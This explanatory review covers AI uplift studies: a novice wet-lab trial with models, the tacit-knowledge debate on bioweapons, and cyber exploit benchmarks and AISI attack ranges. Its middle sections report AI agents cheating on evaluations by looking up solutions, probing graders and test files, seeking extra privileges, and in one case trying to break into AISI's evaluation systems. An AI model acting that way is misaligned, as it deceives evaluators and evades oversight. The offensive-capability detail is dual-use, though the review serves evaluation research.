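The success rate at the bench is 12 out of 56 (about 21%) if everyone who requested the right pieces had a fair chance, but 12 out of 29 (about 41%) if only those with a workable plan did. The recoding therefore nearly doubles the estimate of how well novices carry out the lab work, even though the laboratory results are the same.

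Planning and bench work were about equally large obstacles, measured by how many more people would have succeeded without each one. Bad plans stopped 31 of the 60 people and failures at the bench stopped only 17, but planning came first, so it had more people to stop. If everyone had done the bench work perfectly, all 29 people with a workable plan would have succeeded. If everyone had started with a workable plan and the success rate at the bench had stayed at 41%, about 25 would have. Either change would have roughly doubled the number who succeeded, which was 12.

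### Why 41% may be too high

Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper bound, because nobody can know whether the people with bad plans would have failed at the bench anyway.

The 29 were not a random sample of the participants. The patience or reasoning ability that helped them find a workable plan probably helped them at the bench too. For example, suppose that half of the 60 people were careful workers, who found a workable plan 70% of the time and then carried it out 50% of the time, while the other half managed 27% and 20%. This would produce 29 workable plans and 12 successes, as in the trial. But if all 60 had received a correct plan, 21 people (35%) would have succeeded instead of 25.

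Judging people by their last attempt could also distort the figure. Someone with the right pieces who failed several times through poor technique might have decided that the pieces were wrong and switched to others. The recoding would count this person as a planning failure rather than a bench failure, making novices' technique look better than it was. The figure could also make technique look worse than it was, because a participant who found the right pieces on the last day had only one try but counts as a bench failure just like someone who had been trying for weeks.

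With only 29 people, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 26% to 59%. Even the low end is above the original 21%, but the interval is too wide to establish whether novices with a good plan succeed more than half the time.

Another result from the trial suggests that the bench failures were often near misses. Twenty-two people with models made at least one of the two plasmids to an acceptable standard. If all 22 were among the 29, then 10 of the 17 bench failures came from people who got at least one plasmid nearly or completely right. Ten is the maximum, because some of the 22 may have made one plasmid but used the wrong pieces for the other.

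### Bad advice or bad questions

A participant whose notebook lists the wrong piece of DNA may have ignored a correct answer from the model, or asked for advice without giving it the sequences. The conversations are better evidence of what the model recommended, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

Hong and colleagues had also noticed wrong answers about cloning, but attributed part of the problem to how people used the models. They observed that experts write the questions in biology tests, using technical terms, while a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. This would help explain why novices so often score below the models they use, as they did in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues.

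Comparing the results with the internet group's could help show how much harm the advice did. If that group chose wrong pieces about as often, the models merely failed to prevent a mistake that novices make anyway. If it chose wrong pieces less often, the models probably misled some people who would otherwise have found the answer. The 27 and the four all come from the group with models, so we can't use them to tell which is the case.

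Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the mid-2025 models with models from 2026. They found that the newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered most in the trial, and that they handled poorly written prompts much better. They concluded that a new trial with better models could find more uplift.

The result on prompts may be the more important of the two for novices. Experts could already write the good questions that earlier models needed, so a model that can work from a bad question mainly helps people who can't write a good one. Such a model would also bring the results of novice trials closer to those of question tests, in which every question is clear and complete.

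"Poorly written" can mean at least two things, though. A novice may use the wrong word or leave out information the model needs. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues tried to separate these in a study of beginners who used models to write computer programs. They changed the technical vocabulary in students' prompts to see whether it made a difference, and tracked how students edited prompts that had failed. The information in a prompt predicted success, while weak vocabulary was mostly just a sign of a weak prompt. Students often got stuck making trivial changes to the wording.

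If the same is true in biology, a newer model can give a good answer to a badly worded question, but someone still has to tell it which 17 pieces of DNA are in the freezer. The model can ask for that information, and some of the improvement since 2025 could come from models requesting missing details instead of guessing. A fair test would have to let the conversation continue, because grading only a new model's first answer to an old prompt would miss this improvement.

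*Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) reports a similar jump between generations of models. In this RAND study, eight models designed short pieces of DNA for a machine to make. Models released before GPT-5 consistently missed one requirement. A few lines of code could have fixed the error, but uncorrected it would have ruined the result in a laboratory. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably met the requirement, and their designs passed every check, including an expert's review.

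RAND also had a design for a harmless fluorescent protein made and tested. The design came from an agent running o3, one of the models that Active Site's novices used. The bacteria glowed green, and the agent's laboratory protocol needed only minor changes, though a novice might not have known to make them.

Newer models still make mistakes in cloning. The best pass rate in the tests by Sivakumar and colleagues was 27%. Models could handle many of the individual operations but didn't reliably combine them into a complete design. They seldom failed for lack of basic knowledge. Those tasks are harder than Active Site's, where the pieces were ready-made and only had to be chosen, so the results don't contradict Rodriguez and colleagues. But a novice with a harder task than the trial's would still get many wrong plans, and Sivakumar and colleagues call current systems "convincing enough to mislead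 the users most likely to rely on them".

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

These numbers are relevant to an older argument about whether written instructions can ever be enough. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that science depends on know-how that people pass on through practice and tradition, as well as on explicit methods. Scholars of biological weapons later used this idea to explain why weapons programmes so often disappointed their funders.

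Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel are among the best-known of these scholars. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living organisms are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so they behave unpredictably and working with them takes specialised knowledge. Programmes with money and materials still took a long time and rarely got the results they expected. In this view, the greatest barrier is lack of access to experienced people, and how an organisation manages them also matters, so better instructions would do little to solve either problem.

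Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, applies a similar argument to AI. Laboratory skill includes muscle memory and a trained eye, which people learn from a mentor and can't get from reading. AI therefore changes the risk a great deal if information is the hard part, and much less if physical execution is.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey take the opposite view in RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that they want to drop the presumption that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. They divide tacit knowledge into separate abilities and argue that models can put useful guidance about many of them into words. Their main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb in 2011 after teaching himself the chemistry from online sources. They consider his work more complex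 than handling cells and viruses.

Breivik's example is less decisive than it looks. His notes describe practical choices and repeated troubleshooting that went beyond any written recipe, so he seems to have gained know-how through practice rather than succeeded without it. People also remember his case because he succeeded. To learn how high the barrier is, we would need to know how many others tried and failed.

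Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make SecureBio's own case in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They object to using "tacit knowledge" for everything from holding a pipette to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Learning to carry out a whole protocol in order, or to recognise common problems such as contamination, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions or diagnose new kinds of failure can take years. They argue that the simplest paths to misuse need only the basic skills, so lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence.

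Jia and colleagues note that about 131,500 people received biology degrees in the United States in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in the genetic engineering competition iGEM. This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn the skills, but most of these people had teachers, and the dispute is about people without them. Jia and colleagues' estimates of learning times also come from experienced scientists, who may have forgotten how long the basics took.

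Revill and Jefferson take a position in between, arguing that communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Both groups in the Active Site trial preferred YouTube, which fits this view and also means that some of the erosion happened without AI.

Part of the disagreement is about what "tacit" means. Brent and McKelvey count knowledge as tacit only if people can't easily put it into words, so anything a model can explain no longer counts as tacit. Jia and colleagues also recognise a weak form, which experts could write down but usually don't. Two people could therefore agree about what novices can do with a model and still disagree about whether a tacit knowledge barrier exists.

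### What the trial tells each side

The trial gives the historians some support. Even with a workable plan, 17 of 29 people failed to make both plasmids, although they could try as often as they wanted within eight weeks. Success at cell culture was evidently not enough to produce the virus, either. Of the 53 people with models who had succeeded at cell culture, only 14 (about 26%) went on to produce the virus, compared with 9 of 42 (21%) in the internet group.

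We don't know how many of those later failures were due to poor lab technique. Participants had to choose one of the key materials for virus production themselves, and some had little time left when they started. In cloning, too, almost everyone seemed to have the right materials, but the notebooks showed that fewer did.

SecureBio's argument fits the cell culture results better. Biologists usually learn sterile technique and how to assess cells by eye from a mentor, so Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard for novices. Yet 55% of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or a model. About four fifths of participants also passed the pipetting test. The trial's 156 hours amount to about four weeks of full-time work, so these results are roughly consistent with the claim that people can learn manual techniques in weeks.

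But the same trial shows that experts can be too optimistic about novices. Before the results were in, Hong and colleagues surveyed subject specialists and skilled forecasters, who predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. People who overestimate how much of a sequence a novice can finish might also underestimate how much of their own skill is hard to pass on.

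Rodriguez and colleagues have the strongest evidence against blaming everything on tacit knowledge, since 31 people failed with plans that could not have worked however dexterous they were. Choosing the pieces required reading sequences, which software can do. A defence that relies on such mistakes will weaken as models improve. But the better advice of 2026 models would not necessarily have prevented any of the 17 bench failures.

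None of this tests the historians' larger claim. They studied organisations that had to build laboratories, keep teams together and turn a bench result into a weapon. Active Site's participants worked alone on separate, simplified tasks in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. Even if all of them had succeeded, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could still be right about weapons programmes.

### Experiments that would separate advice from skill

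The cleanest way to measure novices' bench skill is to give them instructions already known to work. A trial could randomly assign novices to receive either a protocol that experts had tested, including the correct materials, or only a model. The protocol group's success rate would measure bench skill without the selection problem that affects the 29. If about 16% succeeded with a model, as in the Active Site trial, and 35% with the tested protocol, roughly 80 people per group would give a good chance of detecting the difference.

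If the tested protocol hardly helped, the historians would have a strong case, at least for basic laboratory work. If it helped a lot, the result would support SecureBio's view and show how much a model could add just by giving correct advice, although a model that watches and corrects someone at the bench might add more.

The reverse experiment keeps the advice but changes who carries it out. A technician could follow each novice's final plan exactly as recorded in the notebook, without corrections. If a plan worked for the technician after failing for the novice, the novice would have carried it out incorrectly. A robot can take the technician's place, as in the DNA-joining test by Liu and colleagues. Most errors in the model's code were wrong equipment names or commands, which the model consistently fixed after seeing the error message once, but a novice gets no error message when a tube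 contains the wrong piece of DNA.

Active Site's eight-week trial was too short to test SecureBio's learning times directly, but a longer one could. If novices with a correct protocol kept improving from month to month, practice alone would eventually remove most of the barrier. If they levelled off well below trained technicians, the work would involve something they could not learn alone.

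## How is a model-written exploit shown to work?

A computer runs an exploit exactly as written, so if it fails, the problem is in the exploit or the test, not in how well a person followed instructions. Evaluators test whether a model can write a working exploit by giving it a copy of a vulnerable program to attack.

The copy runs in a container, a sealed environment that evaluators can easily reset. The model works as an agent, reading code, running commands and trying again until it succeeds, gives up or uses up its budget. An automatic check then tests whether the attack worked.

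The agent must not be able to influence the check on whether its exploit worked. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 72 known flaws in open-source AI software. The agents could read the source code, but an attack counted only if it came through a channel open to an attacker, such as an uploaded file. Only a separate program could inspect the target's protected data and declare success.

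The alternative to running an exploit is to judge from the code alone whether an attack would work. In *VEX-BENCH*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 75 cases in which a program used a component with a known flaw, and asked whether the flaw affected that program. The best two models were right in 88% and 89% of cases, but always answering "no" would have been right in 71%. Five human annotators independently labelled 15 cases at the start, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.67. A working exploit shows that the flaw affects the program, although a failed one doesn't show that the program is safe.

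### What a passed check proves

A capture-the-flag test only checks whether the agent submitted the correct string, called the flag. Cybench, a widely used set of challenges from hacking competitions, works this way. Nobody has to interpret the result, and the same check works for very different problems, from codebreaking to attacks on websites. But a match proves only that the agent obtained the flag, which it could have done without breaking in.

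CyberGym checks for a crash instead. It has 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects, and the agent must write an input that makes the flawed program crash. A crash proves that the agent found a way to reach and trigger the flaw. Attackers often want to do more, such as run their own code, which takes much more work. Lee and Brumley (2026) point out in *ExploitBench* that a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many automatically generated inputs, can also trigger a flaw.

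CVE-Bench, named after the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, checks for an outcome that an attacker might want. Each of its 40 tasks involves a serious flaw in a real web application, and the agent passes if it causes one of several specified kinds of harm, such as making the application unavailable. Each kind of harm needs its own check, which can be wrong. In March 2025, the best agents succeeded at about 10% of the tasks when they had no description of the flaw. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a February 2026 score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 of the tasks.

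*ExploitGym*, another test from 2026, uses 898 flaws in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the core of the Linux operating system. An exploit must start a protected program that prints a flag, and an AI model then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120.

### The 16 flags of ExploitBench

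A pass-or-fail check doesn't show how close a failed agent came to a working exploit. Lee and Brumley therefore divided exploitation into 16 flags at five levels, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses. Their targets are 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome. V8 has strong defences, including a sandbox that confines an attacker who has corrupted part of its memory. Google has already fixed the flaws, but it still offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for each.

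The agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw, and the fix, which reveals where the flaw is. It doesn't receive an example attack. It can alter and rebuild its own copy of V8, but the grader runs every submission on unmodified copies.

At the lowest level, a standard tool records whether the flawed lines ran. At the next level, the grader runs the submission on both the flawed version and the fixed one. The strictest flag at this level requires the flawed version to crash and the fixed one to finish normally, which rules out crashes caused by something else.

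The middle levels require the agent to read or change memory it should not be able to control. To test reading, for example, the grader hides a random number in memory and has the exploit fetch it. A guess would be right at most about once in four billion tries. The exploit must succeed in three rounds, each with a new number and a new memory layout. The grader collects results through a separate channel, so printing the right answer doesn't help. For full control, the exploit must make V8 perform an action a web page can't normally cause, using a random label the grader just created.

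These checks blocked many false claims. Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs and found 429 submissions containing a fixed memory address that the agent had guessed or found earlier. None earned credit, because the addresses changed between rounds. In another 21 serious incidents, agents mostly probed the grader or tried to gain extra privileges, and the test's barriers stopped every attempt.

Strict checks also reject some exploits that work. An exploit gets no credit if it succeeds in only two rounds out of three, or if it gains control in a way the final check doesn't detect. Lee and Brumley accept this because they want to measure how close an agent comes to what an attacker on the web would need. They consider ExploitGym's check better for counting the flaws that lead to code execution of any kind.

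### How far the models got

Lee and Brumley gave each of nine models three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. A turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. For five of the models, the table shows how many of the 41 flaws had at least one attempt that earned each kind of flag.

| What the agent demonstrated | Flags | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
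|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 5 |
| Controlled memory inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Reached memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran arbitrary code | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the models except Mythos Preview were publicly available. Those eight models were each tested on 41 flaws, for 328 combinations. They triggered the flaw in 41% of the combinations, gained some control inside the sandbox in 16%, and got outside it in fewer than 1%. None ran arbitrary code in these runs. GPT-5.5 did so for one flaw when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, instead of the test's standard software. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, credits GPT-5.5 with doing so for two flaws.

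Lee and Brumley say the public models routinely cause crashes, especially with flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages. Flaws in V8's compiler rarely cause a crash, because they make the compiler produce wrong instructions without an obvious memory error.

The sandbox stopped the stronger public models, and Anthropic calls escaping it the next "capability cliff". Mythos Preview escaped on 21 flaws and gained full control on 18 of those, so most of its failures came at or before the escape step. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and sent the transcripts to Lee and Brumley for verification.

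A graded test can also reveal differences between models that an easier one misses. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them. Mythos Preview's large advantage at writing exploits became clear only with harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Newer models have gone further. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Anthropic's self-reported ExploitBench score of 78% for Claude Fable 5. The site describes this as the share of challenges solved, but it may be the average share of the 16 flags earned, a measure Anthropic also reports. Even then, it would be a large advance. An agent that earned every flag up to the edge of the sandbox and none beyond it would score 9 out of 16, or 56%. To average 78%, Fable 5 would have had to get outside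 the sandbox in at least about half of its runs.

Models that anyone can download have improved too. In May 2026, GLM 5.1 gained some control inside the V8 sandbox on only three flaws. Later that year, its successor, GLM 5.3, turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits (Jaeho Lee, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026).

### Flags without an attack

A correct flag is weaker evidence than a random number fetched from memory, because the agent may find the flag without breaking in. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four CTF sets. The agents recovered 1,056 flags, and for each one the team used model graders to find where it first appeared and whether the agent had attacked the target before that.

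The agent had carried out an attack in 72.9% of cases. In another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that it had worked out the flag by reasoning. The remaining 16.2%, or 171 flags, were supported by neither an attack nor confirmed reasoning.

In 151 of those 171 cases, the agent found the flag in the target environment without demonstrating an attack. In 17 it remembered the flag or looked it up, and in one it guessed it. In one of the 17, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to its target, so it found the organisers' published solution, which contained the flag. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the file it was supposed to analyse, wrote that the challenge was well known, and produced the flag from memory. Ordinary CTF scoring counts both as successes.

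Cybench had the largest share of unsupported flags, at 31%, while the best of the four sets had 8.6%. When the team counted only flags that followed an attack, every model's score fell by 17% to 23%, and the ranking changed considerably. That count is probably too harsh, since it also excludes flags that agents legitimately worked out by reasoning. It can also be hard to tell an attack from a shortcut, especially on simple challenges. Security researchers who rechecked a sample agreed with about 94% of the verdicts that an attack had occurred, but only 87% of the verdicts that it had not.

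Access to the web makes shortcuts more common. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a web search tool and 23 Cybench challenges, at first without telling them not to look for solutions. The models passed 41.5% of the time. In 37% of those passes, the model had searched for a published solution or looked for the answer in the test's own files. Passes without these shortcuts made up 26% of all attempts.

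The lower figure understates what the models could do, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to solve the challenge honestly. When the researchers told the models to solve the challenges legitimately, the rate of clean passes rose to 36%. Without that instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 had passed 19 challenges, eight of them cleanly. With it, the model passed 20, all cleanly, so it must have solved at least eight of the 11 on which it had previously cheated. By this comparison, cheating raised the models' overall score by closer to 5 percentage points than 15.

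A sterner instruction, which threatened automatic failure, cut the share of passes that involved cheating to 6%, but eight models still had at least one such pass. Seven models that had not previously probed the test's own files began to do so, which suggests that instructions can redirect cheating as well as reduce it.

Earlier estimates were far lower. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in 2025 that agents had passed by cheating in at least 0.3% of their Cybench logs. They counted only successful cheating and divided it by all attempts at the tasks, including failed ones. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass in which the agent tried to cheat, even if cheating didn't help it pass, and divided by passes alone. These differences explain part of the gap, and other evaluations may have had rules or restrictions that discouraged cheating.

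Explicit rules don't stop models from cheating either. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute tested for cheating on cyber tasks tried it at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt triggered a security alert.

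Asking the models afterwards is not a reliable way to detect cheating, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Simple searches of the records don't work well either. Milner and colleagues tried a keyword detector, which picked out 28% of the flags that followed a real attack and 29% of the unsupported ones. AISI has people review transcripts before it publishes capability results, and it also uses a model to monitor for cheating.

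### Leaked answers

An agent that can't look up a solution online can still remember one from its training data. Milner and colleagues cite a study in which agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in a reused CTF set but 6.3% of those in live competitions. Memory may explain some of the difference, although the live challenges may also have been harder.

The surest remedy is to use targets that nobody has written about. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports results for 100 private web targets, each counted as solved only if the agent proves all four stages of an attack. As of late November 2026, the top model listed, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22. Because the targets are private, outsiders can't check whether they are fair.

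In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) tested defence by planting new flaws in 250 copies of real programs and asking agents to find and repair them. They published 100 of the tasks so that others could inspect them and kept 150 private. The checks reject published fixes for older flaws in the same programs, so an agent can't pass by remembering one.

### When the check is wrong

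An automatic check can also pass an attack that failed. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for tests of AI agents and used it to audit CVE-Bench. CVE-Bench tested for one type of database attack by looking for a certain command in the database's log, but the command could appear there even if the database had never carried it out. This mistake overstated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

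Another check was supposed to detect when an agent had tricked the application into contacting a forbidden server. But it recorded any contact with the server, so an agent could pass by contacting the server itself. The auditors became suspicious because agents passed this check consistently. When the auditors closed the loophole, success rates fell by 10 points.

These overstatements can't apply to the overall scores CVE-Bench first published, because the best was about 13%. They presumably apply to the agents or types of attack in the audit. Version 2.0 includes the repairs, but *CyberEvolver* lists GPT-5.3-Codex's 90% under version 1.0. Some of the rise from 10% may therefore come from attacks that a corrected check would have rejected.

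A check can work as designed and still accept a different attack from the one being tested. Hamin and Edelman found that in almost 5% of the logs from their own version of CVE-Bench, agents had passed by crashing the server with a generic attack instead of using the intended flaw. The application did become unavailable, so the harm was real, but the result was poor evidence that the agent could exploit that flaw.

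Zhu and colleagues examined ten other popular tests of AI agents, including Cybench. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant ability or fail despite having it. Seven of the ten had checks that didn't reliably detect success. On one customer-service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Evaluators can catch many such faults with little effort by confirming that a do-nothing agent fails and that a known solution passes.

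### When failure means too little

Faulty tests can also make models look weaker than they are. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 browser tasks in one general computer-use test no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered the leading open-source agent's score on that part of the test by 28 percentage points.

Tight budgets can also hide what a model can do. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex agent succeeded 38.4% of the time with its default settings and 46.3% when it could process more text. Kouremetis and colleagues stopped each attempt after 30 minutes, and Milner and colleagues stopped each one once it had cost $3. Mythos Preview's attempts on ExploitBench cost $204 on average. Those targets were much harder, but a $3 limit would have hidden most of what the model could do.

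Whether a test limits time or turns also matters. Lee and Brumley note that under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, some models took about eight times as many turns as others. A model on a slow connection would get fewer chances to correct its errors, although an attacker could wait longer. Limiting turns avoids this problem, but it gives every model the same number of turns regardless of how much reasoning it does in each.

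More turns might not have helped the public models much on ExploitBench, because their failures did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. But some models gave up early, so Lee and Brumley repeated the test with occasional reminders to continue or submit what they had. With reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 flaws to eight, partly because about three times as many of its runs ended early with technical errors.

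Refusals can also lower a score. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if a safety filter blocks the request. This is reasonable for someone choosing a product, but an attacker may have a model that doesn't refuse.

### One attempt or ten

If an agent has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Seven attempts give it a better than even chance, and 29 give it a 95% chance.

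An average score of 10% across many tasks doesn't show how many the agent would solve with more attempts. If the agent has a 10% chance on every task, ten attempts at each would solve about 65% of the tasks. If it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the others, ten attempts would still solve only 10%. Evaluators who give the agent one attempt per task can't distinguish between these cases.

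Real agents fall in between. In the defence test by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67% of its attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved about 99% of them within four attempts, but it solved only 79%. It solved 132 tasks every time, 66 some of the time and 52 never, so retries helped only with the 66. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64% of its attempts, but it solved only 44 tasks some of the time, so four attempts raised its score only to 73%.

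Exploit tests with few attempts are also noisy. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each model once per challenge under each set of instructions. Even when the agent did not cheat in either of two runs, one run passed and the other failed 19% of the time. They estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about four of the 23 challenges by chance.

ExploitBench reports the best of three attempts, because Lee and Brumley want to know what a model can achieve at all. Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 flaws, typically in two of the three attempts, which suggests that most of these successes did not depend on rare luck.

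An attacker benefits from the best attempt only if they can tell which one it was. This is usually easy with exploits. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call offensive success "self-certifying", because a captured flag or a working exploit proves that the attack succeeded. A repair is harder to verify, since it may block the known attack but leave similar ones open. A laboratory protocol is also harder to verify, since someone has to try it at the bench.

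Mythos Preview's 123 attempts on ExploitBench cost an average of $204 each, or about $25,000 in total, which is $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. An attacker can also make repeated attempts on their own copy of any software they can obtain, such as a browser. If the target is a private service, they have to make their attempts on the real system, where each failure could alert the defenders.

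## Do exploits that pass tests work against real systems?

An exploit that passes a sealed test has worked against one program, set up in one way, with nobody defending it. But someone attacking a company often doesn't know what software it runs or how that software is configured. The first machine they break into rarely holds what they want, so they have to move through others, collecting passwords and permissions as they go. They also have to keep security software and staff from noticing them and shutting them out.

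Capture-the-flag challenges are a weak test of whether exploits work against real systems. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticises them as unrealistic, too simple for advanced models and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines for a model to attack.

Staying unnoticed gets harder as an attack gets longer. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and each has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that leads someone to stop it. An attacker who makes no other mistakes would finish about 19% of the time (0.95^32). With a 1% chance per step, the figure rises to about 72%. In a test where nobody responds to alarms, the attacker would succeed every time in either case.

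### Two networks without defenders

AISI built a range called The Last Ones to simulate an attack on a small company. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On single expert-level challenges, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

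The averages imply that Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts completed about 18 steps each. If the model had been equally likely to fail at every step, they would have ended after about 12. The model therefore probably got stuck at a few hard steps late in the attack, or ran out of its budget of 100 million tokens. AISI found that results were still improving at that limit.

Mythos Preview did not finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers, so the result reveals little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model then finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts,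 the difference between three and six on The Last Ones could be chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

Neither range had active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

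AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, helped review its defences. The network has separate sections for offices, administrators and researchers. The models started from a machine that could reach the network but had no login for it, and they had to gain control of the research section.

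AISI planted weaknesses in The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy. A failure on Zero Energy is therefore hard to interpret, because there might have been no way in, but a success is more convincing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models in its title succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on AISI's cyber range. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months on the network.

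A typical run took longer, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Given only the goal, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
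| Route planted by AISI | Yes | No |
| Automatic protection on the machines | No | Yes |
| Staff or AI responding to an attack | No | No |
| Best result | 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Three things made Zero Energy easier than it looks. AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards login details in a computer's memory, because they didn't work well on simulated machines. The computers also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Finally, a mistake in the router's set-up let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines meant to block access. The models might have been able to break into those machines too, but the result isn't evidence that they could.

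Other differences between Zero Energy and a real company could make a real network easier or harder to attack. Zero Energy has no cloud services, which most companies rely on and which bring their own defences and weaknesses. It also has no real users or forgotten old machines, which often give attackers an easy way in, so a real network of the same design might be less secure in this respect.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar gap between breaking in and going unnoticed. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion tasks, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although the same model solved Zero Energy. The two evaluators presumably mean different things by "hardened",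 and a company can't assume that its network resembles either one's targets.

AISI has tested several models on a more realistic target, a test copy of its own computer systems with the same defences and detection tools as the live version. AISI reports that every model found problems worth fixing, but a weakness may be worth fixing and still be several steps away from a successful break-in.

### Hundreds of flaws in Firefox

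A different advantage of testing on widely used software is that its maintainers can confirm whether a flaw is real. In early 2026 Anthropic worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic also asked the model to exploit what it had found. After several hundred attempts, it had working exploits for only two of the 22 vulnerabilities. Both worked only in a test environment that lacked some of Firefox's protections, most importantly the sandbox, which limits the damage an attacker can do after taking over the part of the browser that displays a web page. Anthropic said that Firefox's other layers of defence would have been effective against these exploits, and it reported none that would have worked against an ordinary user's browser.

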